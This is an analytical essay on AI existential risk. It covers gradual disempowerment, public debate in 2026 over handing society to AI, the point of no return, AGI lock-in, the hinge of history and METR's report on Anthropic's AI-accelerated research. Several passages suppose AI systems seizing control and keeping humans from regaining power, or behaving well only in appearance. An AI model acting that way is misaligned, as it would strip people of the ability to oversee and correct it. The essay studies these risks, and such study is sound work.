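In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental improvements in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by gradually eroding human influence over the main systems of society. Current trends and incentives could be enough to drive this process, without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI.

The argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they cannot run without people. Employers pay people because they need their labour, and people spend their wages on what they want. If AI systems do the same work better and more cheaply, each company has a reason to use them. Wages then shrink as a share of income, so companies produce less for wage earners and more for whoever has the money. Those buyers might be a few owners, or AI systems that buy energy and computing power for a company.

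People still create most of the news, stories and arguments that influence other people. AI systems can produce these much faster and tailor them to each reader. If media companies publish whatever holds attention best, people will have less say over which ideas spread, and the ideas that spread may benefit them less.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of government revenue. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies, and used AI for its policing and paperwork, would have less reason to fear a strike or a mutiny.

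Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to repair. People who lose their wages can ask the state to tax AI companies and share out the money, but by then the state may depend on those companies, which can also hire lobbyists. Voters could overrule the lobbyists, but their opinions would come partly from news and advice that the companies' AI systems write. And a government that hardly needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools that teach people to judge such advice.

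Oil states suggest how far this could go. Saudi Arabia's government has relied mainly on oil revenue for decades. It collects no income tax on its citizens' wages, and the country has no elected national parliament. Norway also grew rich on oil, but it was already an established democracy when oil companies made the first big discovery there in 1969, and it still is one. A state that needs its people less does not necessarily stop serving them. However, people still staff Norway's army and ministries, and advanced AI might replace them.

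The chance to keep control would disappear gradually. It would be gone once people could no longer use their remaining influence to regain what they had lost. For example, while a general strike can still stop production, workers can threaten one to win laws that protect their share of income. Once a strike could no longer stop production, they would have to rely on goodwill to keep that share.

An observer would probably see output rising, services getting cheaper and elections held on schedule. The warning signs would be in statistics such as the share of national income that goes to wages, or how often government policy follows public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society. Most of these remedies take years, so people would have to start while the statistics still looked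 fairly normal.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI weakens economic and political systems until they are likely to collapse. It says accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because advanced chips come from a supply chain that crosses many countries and needs stable governments. Badly decayed institutions might therefore halt AI progress and give people time to recover. Erosion looks more dangerous if institutions keep working well for AI companies and fail only everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives, and nobody has yet shown that human influence over society is falling in the way it describes.

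### Handover

A handover is a transfer of control that people choose or knowingly accept. In late 2026, the heads of several AI companies began to argue publicly about handovers.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard on October 22, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*. Speaking for himself, he published a version of the lecture in Hyperdimensional as *The Silent Consensus*. The title refers to the belief that humans will inevitably give up their primacy in world affairs. Ball thinks this belief is common in the AI industry, though few people state it openly.

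Ball rejects that outcome but explains why it might happen. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and run factories better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happens across the whole economy, humans lose their primacy over commerce, even though each decision to delegate made sense to the people who made it. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any owner wanting people to lose power, so solving alignment would not prevent it. Ball accepts that no "we" controls the world. He wants to keep only humans' collective position as "the Earth's prime actor", which is close to the no-rival claim.

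The pressure to hand decisions to AI could be strong even if the systems were perfectly aligned. Suppose a bank's AI makes a thousand lending decisions an hour, and a person needs six minutes to check one. The bank would need a hundred people working at all times to check every decision. If the AI is nearly always right, they will find almost nothing to correct, and a rival without reviewers will have lower costs. The bank may keep a few people to sign forms while the AI makes the decisions.

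TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a November 22 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. The next day he added that the path was not inevitable, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). The statistician Will Fithian, whom Common Dreams quoted, broadly agreed with the post but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down, or that governments should make it do so.

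On November 25 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some people at Anthropic believed humans should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep control. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and notes that Anthropic disputed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a post reproduced in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that people have defended autocracy since ancient times by claiming that it makes better and faster decisions, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

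Amodei also distinguished governing from doing tasks. He thinks it is often desirable for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug without help, though he would accept limits where automation puts many people out of work. He also wants limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and he does not expect it to be safe for Anthropic's Claude models to do this without meaningful human supervision. The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it is harder to maintain in Ball's scenario, where people give up authority by automating one task after another, without ever voting to be governed by machines.

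On November 30, OpenAI went further than Wang or Amodei. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it said that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It therefore proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

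To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came *i*-th in a text of *N* words, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate it with little computation and use it to compare models. But perplexity does not measure how much authority people have given a model, so even a strict limit on perplexity would not stop Ball's company from removing its managers.

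All three executives said they opposed a handover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026), replied that opposing it is easier than proposing something else. He thinks every known alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. He had written in a newsletter the day before that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He quotes roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who says that organisations of every kind have succeeded by giving more and more of themselves over to AI. He also describes the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal that people use aligned AI systems to monitor misaligned ones and stay ahead of them. Barak thinks people will lose control on the current path, and his proposal would need a cap on the rate of progress that nobody yet knows how to set.

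A few people defend handover, including Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He distinguishes handover from the view that AI should replace humans whatever happens to them. He sees the state as a service provider, and does not mind who provides the service as long as it serves people well.

Alexander's main argument concerns tyranny. Workers and soldiers who believe in democracy now stand in the way of would-be dictators, but if AI replaces both, whoever commands the AI soldiers can seize power. Requiring several officials to approve each order would not help much, since those officials could conspire. He concludes that the AI soldiers would have to be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He admits that this already hands over control, as relying on human soldiers does now, but is "just more final". He then imagines an honest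 and very able AI running for president, and asks readers why they would vote for a worse human.

Ball would answer that a citizen's standing does not depend on being wiser than a neighbour, so the existence of a wiser machine would not remove it. The two disagree about whether self-government is valuable for its own sake, and no forecast about AI will settle that.

Their disagreement matters less for the point of no return. On this route, people reach it when they can no longer take back the power they handed over, which may be years after the transfer. Voters who elected an AI president for four years could choose someone else next time, provided that elections still worked. An army of AI soldiers would be much harder to recall. If the soldiers' idea of democracy were slightly wrong, people who wanted to correct it would have to overcome the soldiers first.

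A handover would be the easiest of the three routes to see, because it would leave a record in laws, contracts and votes, but many observers might approve of it. The less formal transfers inside companies would be harder to detect. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to get reports on how much of AI development the developers have automated.

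### Whether the loss has a date

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay objected that historians could date a takeover but not a point of no return. Saying when it became too late requires judging what people could have done at each moment if they had tried. In principle they could always do something, since a programmer could type out the code of a safe superintelligence. A useful definition therefore has to count only what people could feasibly do with the knowledge they have. Even then, their influence probably declines gradually. Kokotajlo had written that control might slip away over several years, or might have been doing so for years already. A critic replied that this was the normal case and that the essay treated it as an afterthought. Kokotajlo said he would be happy to call the point of no return a toy model.

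One critic added that a pessimist should think most of the loss has already happened. On that view, people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, and some when Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work in 1960 to work on the control of machines. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, he places the point of no return at the moment when most of what is left has gone.

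His answer is easier to assess if we define *s*(*t*) as the share of the risk that an effort starting at time *t* could remove. On his definition, the point of no return is the time when *s*(*t*) has fallen to some small fraction, perhaps a tenth, of its value today, *s*(0). If *s* is 5 percent today, the point comes when it reaches 0.5 percent, regardless of its value in 1960. This is the right measure for someone deciding what to do next, because they can't use influence that has already been lost.

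The date depends heavily on the chosen fraction. If *s* halves every year, it falls to half its present value in one year but takes about 3.3 years to fall to a tenth. And if people reset the baseline each year to the influence they then have, the point at which a tenth remains will always be about 3.3 years away, even when they have almost no influence left. To avoid this, they would have to pick a starting date and keep to it.

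A more serious difficulty is that influence can also recover. If the point of no return depends on political will, which comes and goes, it is hard to see how passing that point could be permanent. A government that ignores AI risk this year may change its mind after an accident or an election. If AI put many people out of work, voters might elect a party that promised to stop it. Opinion in the United States was already shifting in 2026. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence.

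The definition can allow for recovery if the point of no return is the time after which *s* stays low for good, so that temporary dips do not count. But nobody can be sure at the time whether a dip is temporary, so people might recognise the point only long afterwards. Lost will may also return too slowly to help. Four years is a long wait for an election if AI systems change greatly every few months. A government that had come to rely on AI companies for its revenue, advice and police might also have no independent will left to recover.

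### A country that could not afford to switch off

Suppose AI systems run a country's power grid, payments and hospitals, and the government could still switch them off, but doing so would cause economic collapse. People sometimes call this a soft point of no return. At a hard point of no return, the systems could stop anyone from switching them off.

A high cost alone does not make it too late to switch AI systems off. Suppose switching off would cost a country 30 percent of its national income for five years, or one and a half years' income in total, while an AI catastrophe would cost it the equivalent of fifty years' income. If switching off removed the danger completely, the country would gain on average as long as the chance of catastrophe was above 3 percent. If other countries left their systems running, so that switching off removed only a fifth of the danger, the chance would have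 to be above 15 percent.

A government that believed the danger was well above the threshold could therefore still act, so by that standard the country would not have passed the point of no return. But its citizens might never believe the danger was that high. If the systems behaved well, sincerely or not, the evidence of danger would be weak, while everyone could see how switching them off would harm hospitals. People may also resist for reasons that have little to do with money, such as attachment to the systems. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it soon brought the model back for paying customers. It still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which suggests that attachment alone can be overcome.

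The government could also prepare in advance to make giving up AI less disruptive, by training staff to work without it and keeping manual backups for essential services. If these preparations took six years and had not already begun, the country would pass the point of no return six years before the danger became uncontrollable, with no visible event to mark it.

Europe's dependence on Russian gas shows that dependence can fall faster than people expect when there are other suppliers. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and about 15 percent in 2023, after it had invaded Ukraine and cut off much of the supply itself. European governments paid high prices, but they could buy gas from Norway and the United States. A country that had let AI systems run its hospitals for twenty years might have no replacement for them, because it might have stopped training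 doctors who could work without AI.

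## Would the outcome be permanent, and is this period decisive?

A permanent loss of control over AI would be a stronger reason to act quickly than a temporary one, but how much stronger depends on whose lives a person counts. Someone who cares only about people alive today should fear a loss that lasts beyond their lifetimes about as much as a permanent loss, while a longtermist, who gives great weight to the very distant future, should fear a permanent loss far more.

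Permanence is also a matter of degree. If humans who had lost control had a 10 percent chance of regaining it each century, they would wait ten centuries on average. If the chance were one in a million, the average wait would be a million centuries. Anyone who claims the loss would be lasting has to explain what would keep the chance so low for so long.

### The mechanism of lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the best-known explanation in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). The philosopher William MacAskill restates it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Imagine that after the arrival of AGI one country, company or alliance dominates the world, and that its leaders want a particular constitution to hold indefinitely. Earlier rulers could not arrange this, because they died and could neither choose their successors' values nor build institutions that would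 reliably carry out their wishes. An AGI is software, so it does not age and its operators can copy it exactly. The leaders could take these steps:

1. They train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal. This requires a solution to alignment that still works in cases the drafters never imagined.
2. They let the AGI run the country, or they build all military and police systems to obey the constitution and to defer to the AGI in disputes. This works only if nobody can secretly build a disloyal force.
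3. They store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. No single disaster must be able to destroy them all.
4. They reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions, which change as they learn, have kept their goals. The original must be able to tell what a much-changed successor wants, and the working versions must accept its verdict.
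5. They keep any outside rival from becoming strong enough to overthrow the arrangement.

MacAskill compares the reloading step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

Storage is the easiest step. Suppose engineers keep ten copies, each with a 1 percent chance of damage in any year, and replace damaged copies every year from an intact one. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, which is about 1 in 100 billion over a billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a world war or a flaw in software that all ten sites use could destroy them together.

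Checking that an AGI still has its original goals is much harder. Training mixes whatever goals a neural network has with everything else it learns, so engineers can't just compare them with the original, as they could if the goals were kept in a separate file. An original reloaded after a thousand years would also have to learn what had happened since, partly from the systems it was supposed to check, and they could mislead it.

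According to Forethought, a single country's leaders could lock in their regime without dominating the whole world, and keep it for as long as the country held a stable share of global power. Two countries could also make a binding treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle once people can read an AGI's goals from its weights.

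An AI system that had seized control would have to take similar steps to preserve its own goals. It would face its own alignment problem, because it would have to build successors that shared those goals. If it failed, its successors might pursue other goals, but humans would still not be back in charge. The third premise of the argument for urgency therefore requires only that whichever AI systems hold power keep preventing humans from regaining it, not that any one set of values be fully locked in. Systems with many different goals would have a reason to keep humans out of power.

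### Lasting effects short of lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in more broadly than most people would. They count a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, even if nothing about it stays fixed. MacAskill sees no sharp line between this kind of lock-in and weaker effects, so he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An event has this property if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good the future is likely to be. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, but which country won could still make a difference a million years later.

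MacAskill describes several ways an outcome could become permanent. If Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A future dictator might not need to spy on the population if most of it were AI systems he had designed to approve of him. A democracy could cause a milder version of the same problem by designing its successors to share its present moral views, because new generations would then stop correcting the errors of old ones. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them.

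Leaders could begin working towards permanent rule before they had the tools for it. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such terms, each twice as long as the last, would add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 95 percent chance of surviving each term, its chance of surviving all seventeen would be about 42 percent. At 80 percent a term, it would be only about 2 percent. The strategy therefore works only for a government that is already very secure, but such a government's rule could become irreversible before anyone had invented the means of ruling forever.

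In an estimate also published by Forethought, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Someone who agrees with him can accept that lasting harm may come soon and still worry more about a human dictator with loyal AI than about AI that rebels. That affects the choice of remedies, since putting all advanced AI under one government might reduce the danger of rebellion but make a dictatorship easier.

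MacAskill questions whether even human extinction would permanently end civilisation in this part of the universe. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens a roughly even chance of settling this part of the universe. After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who calls the takeover a disaster for the long-run future must therefore believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, which some people dispute.

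### Reasons to doubt permanence

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, concedes in *Weak point in most important century lock in* (Cold Takes) that his earlier treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He still finds lock-in plausible, but the idea faces several serious objections.

Attempts to make a regime permanent have a poor record. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. The First Emperor of Qin expected his descendants to rule for ten thousand generations, but his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after it unified China. However, many regimes fell because founders died, heirs quarrelled or soldiers changed sides, and AI could remove all of these causes. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a long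 period of change can end in stability, but it isn't evidence that history has a stable state to settle into.

People have been better at destroying things permanently than at preserving them. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. The Catholic Church later lost much of its power in France, but Catharism never recovered. Once the last believers were dead, nobody had to keep suppressing it. Human extinction would be permanent in the same way. If humans survived under AI rule, however, the AI systems would have to keep them out of power for the outcome to be permanent.

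Competition has also brought down many regimes. AI would weaken this objection only if one group got far ahead of the rest, or if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage. If it did not, AI systems might keep fighting and replacing one another, but humans would not necessarily benefit. In the early eighteenth century, the Iroquois protected their independence partly by playing Britain off against France. They lost much of that leverage when France surrendered Canada in 1763. Humans could bargain with competing AI systems in a similar way only while they had something useful to those systems.

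Values also drift. Exact copying would prevent accidental changes, but an AI system that learns has to change somewhat, and one that stopped learning would eventually misjudge a changing world. A regime with no rivals could survive without adapting, so drift is a stronger objection where competition persists. Distance might also make drift harder to stop. The nearest star system is about four light-years away and the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, so a central authority could not supervise distant settlements closely. It could send a copy of the same AGI to each settlement, but the copies would then have different experiences.

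Outside shocks such as droughts, epidemics and inventions have destabilized many governments. AI could help people, or an AI regime, predict natural disasters and prepare for them. Inventions would stop being a source of shocks at technological maturity, the hypothetical stage at which everything that can be discovered has been. But a new regime would first have to survive the years when inventions were arriving fastest. If it ran on many copies of one system, a single unforeseen error could affect every copy at once.

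Competition, drift and shocks therefore give more reason to doubt that one regime would last forever than to expect humans to take back control. Humans would have the best chance of regaining control if a shock disabled the AI systems but left alive people who could run things without them.

### The hinge of history

If AI could fix the course of the distant future, people living just before that would be extraordinarily influential. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, doubts that people alive today have such unusual influence.

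He measures a person's influence by the expected good they could do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of saving them for later. He then examines the claim that people today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live, and suggests reading "the very most influential" as the top million.

MacAskill's main argument starts from what someone should believe before looking at any evidence about the present. He says people should reason as if they were random members of the whole population. A person in Britain who knew nothing else about themselves should put their chance of being among the country's thousand strongest people at 1,000 in 66.4 million. Now suppose that 100 trillion people will live in total. The prior probability, meaning the probability before any evidence, of being among the million most influential is

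1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

The true population could be far larger. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, so even a billion people per century would add up to 10,000 trillion people. If their descendants settled a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy at the same density, there would be a trillion trillion people, and the prior would be one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares these odds to those of dealing a royal flush three times in a row.

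Evidence can raise a low prior, by an amount given by Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. According to MacAskill, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Reaching 10 million would take about fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3, all supporting the claim. MacAskill thinks the case for a decisive century rests on informal arguments and should not count for much more than one good trial.

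He adds that the conclusion is "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but a random-looking order gives no reason to doubt the shuffle. If the cards come out in perfect order, it is more likely that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if someone concludes that they live at the most important moment in history, a mistake in their reasoning may be the more likely explanation. Even if only one person in a thousand would make such a mistake in an ordinary period, with a prior of 1 in 100 million the chance that the conclusion is correct would be only about 1 in 100,000.

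People have believed before that their own period was decisive. In the third century BC, the Qin adviser Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill cites this as an example of how present events look more important than distant ones. The example is imperfect because the conquest did matter for a very long time, and China had emperors, with interruptions, until 1912. But later rulers reunified the country several times, so the chance to unify it did not come only once in 10,000 ages.

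MacAskill also argues from history that if knowledge has been making each generation more influential than the one before, the most influential people are probably still to come. An educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw. The same person probably accepted slavery and torture, and knew nothing of most threats to human survival. That person would have done more good by passing resources to people today than by trying to improve the distant future directly. Some threats were still unknown even in 1970, when nobody had yet described nuclear winter.

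### How strong the case against a hinge is

Strong evidence can overcome even a very low prior. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 million chance of winning can become almost certain of having won by checking the numbers, because a losing ticket would almost never appear to match. Nobody has evidence that strong about the long-run effects of AI. Measurements of AI progress can show that systems are becoming more capable, but they provide little evidence about whether the results will last for a million years.

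In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's claim is different from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and becomes astronomically numerous. If people knew that, they would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. Parfit, by contrast, thought the period decisive because humanity might not survive it.

The obvious correction is to say that the *expected* future population is astronomical, which allows for a serious chance of early extinction. Andreas Mogensen shows that this greatly changes the arithmetic. If *N* is the number of people living now or in the future, in millions, then the prior probability of being among the most influential million is the average of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*), not one divided by the average of *N*, written 1/E(*N*).

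Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90 percent chance that a trillion trillion people will follow. The average population is enormous, so 1/E(*N*) is about one in a million trillion. But if this generation is the last, *N* is only 7,700, so

E(1/*N*) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last generation would give a prior of about 1 in 7.7 million. With the prior at 1 in 77,000, a Bayes factor of about 8,600 would raise the probability to 1 in 10, which still requires a lot of evidence, but far less than a factor of 10 million would.

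But nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that humanity soon dies out. That possibility does not make people today any more likely to be unusually influential members of a civilisation that lasts. Still, someone who takes extinction seriously cannot dismiss the idea that we live at the hinge of history just by imagining how many people could live in the future.

Mogensen also points out that MacAskill's argument from the past implies that people today are more influential than everyone before them. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the same random-sampling rule gives a prior of at most 1 in 100,000 for being among the most influential million so far. MacAskill accepts the conclusion despite this low prior, on fairly ordinary historical evidence, and it is hard to see why similar evidence could not support a claim about the future too. Mogensen also objects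 that MacAskill never clearly separates spending resources from investing them. Persuading people to abandon torture, for example, changes the future through what later people do, so it could count as either.

MacAskill himself thinks the best evidence for a hinge is that the economy cannot keep growing as it does now. World output grows by about 3.5 percent a year. Even at 2 percent, it would increase by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ over 10,000 years, reaching 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth can therefore last for only a very small part of a long history. People invent things faster in such a period, so they are also more likely to invent whichever technology decides the future. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential time is one of rapid growth should think there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within these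 10,000 years.

MacAskill accepts that inference but notes that it does not distinguish this century from the next hundred. The present is also unusual in that everyone lives on one planet, where one disaster could reach everyone and a person can communicate with almost anyone in seconds. But this may remain true for thousands of years, so it does not distinguish this century either. Settling other planets would also give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow the settlers.

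His Forethought estimate still implies that this century is very influential. If a third of the variance disappears this century and the rest disappears evenly over the following 10,000 centuries, this century will matter about 5,000 times as much as each later one. He does not say that the rest will disappear evenly, so a later century might matter even more than this one.

The argument for urgency compares what people can do now with what they will be able to do in ten or twenty years. It doesn't require that we live at the hinge of history, since people in the year 50,000 could be more influential than either group. But MacAskill's doubts do apply to one version of the argument. If AI developers will soon build a superintelligence whose goals determine the entire future, then people alive today must be among the most influential who will ever live. Anyone who finds that implausible has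 a reason to doubt the premise. A more modest premise, that AI may soon take away human control for a few thousand years or kill everyone alive, is less vulnerable to this objection.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for a dangerous stage that a civilisation might pass through after it gains the power to destroy itself and before it learns to control that power. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that longtermists need this idea more than many of them realise. They often say that existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, is high, and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. Thorstad shows that a high risk usually makes reducing it less valuable, unless the risk later becomes very small.

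Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and that humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20 percent every century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century. Lowering the risk to 0.1 percent every century raises that to nearly a thousand times.

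Now suppose people can reduce the risk by a fraction *f*, but only this century. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. If humanity survives, this century and all later ones are together worth *v*/*r*, so the reduction is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving the risk this century is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Even eliminating it this century is worth only one century, because people must face the same danger again in the next.

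These numbers are larger if future centuries are better than this one, but they increase much more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of the present century's value. In the last two columns, the *n*th century from now is worth *n* times or *n*² times as much as this one.

| Risk in every century | Constant value | Value grows as *n* | Value grows as *n*² |
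|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Thorstad also considers an action that reduces the risk in every future century. If each century has the same value and the risk starts at 20 percent per century, cutting that risk by 10 percent is worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by 90 percent is worth forty-five centuries.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries. If the later risk falls only to 1 percent, the same cut is worth about 1.6 centuries. If the risk falls to 0.01 percent, but only after ten dangerous centuries, the cut is worth about 27 centuries. A longtermist who thinks the risk is high must therefore believe that it will fall very far and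 fairly soon. Thorstad thinks this belief is not well supported.

One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's argument, replies that even 0.01 percent a century is implausibly high, because it would leave humanity with practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years. The commenter notes that engineers routinely cut the failure rates of aircraft and rockets by more than the 2,000-fold needed to go from 20 percent to 0.01 percent. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, which would be impossible after human extinction.

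Superintelligence is one of the few things that might greatly reduce later risks. An AGI that could enforce a constitution for a million years could also enforce a ban on engineered plagues for that long. A longtermist who makes this argument needs lock-in to be feasible, because safety would have to last too. A critic who believes that no institution can last that long has reason to doubt both permanent tyranny and permanent safety, although extinction would still be permanent.

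Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable even if its value is not astronomical. If the risk of extinction this century were 20 percent, cutting it to 18 percent would save an expected 160 million lives in a population of eight billion. Someone who gave no weight to future generations could still think that worth a great deal of effort, and if the chance to reduce the risk would be gone in ten years, they would have a reason to start before then.

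## How long the window is thought to be

A simple subtraction gives the time that people have left to start on any one remedy:

useful window = time to the point of no return − lead time of the remedy

Suppose a forecaster expects the point of no return in 30 months, and a law on safety testing would take 18 months from first draft to enforcement. Legislators then have 12 months in which to start. They would have to start today if the point of no return came 12 months earlier than forecast, an error of 40 percent, and would have 24 months if it came 12 months later.

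Both quantities can change. Before 2020, the fastest development of a new vaccine had taken about four years, but companies had Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence. People can also postpone the point of no return. If AI companies agreed to stop frontier development for a year, the date in the example would be 42 months away, and the legislators would have 24 months instead of 12. Someone who thinks a pause solves nothing by itself could still want one for this reason.

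Most forecasters predict something other than the point of no return. Mowshowitz lists six events that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of every human. Two forecasts may therefore be about different events, so comparing their dates isn't enough to tell whether they agree.

### METR's report on Anthropic

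On November 5, 2026, METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and data on computing power, and they interviewed about fifteen employees.

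METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's calculation that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

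METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this number very uncertain and thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

The cause of the speedup affects what happens next. If a better training method had doubled the speed once, progress might continue at the new speed. If AI systems are causing the speedup, this is an early form of recursive self-improvement, and the pace may keep rising. Staff told METR that AI still mainly assists human researchers and seldom contributes on its own, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months,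 but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because they were quick answers to informal polls and because one person's productivity is not the same as a company's progress. Both figures could still be roughly right. If the tasks that take up 55 percent of a project's time went twelve times faster with AI, and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, went no faster, the project would go about twice as fast.

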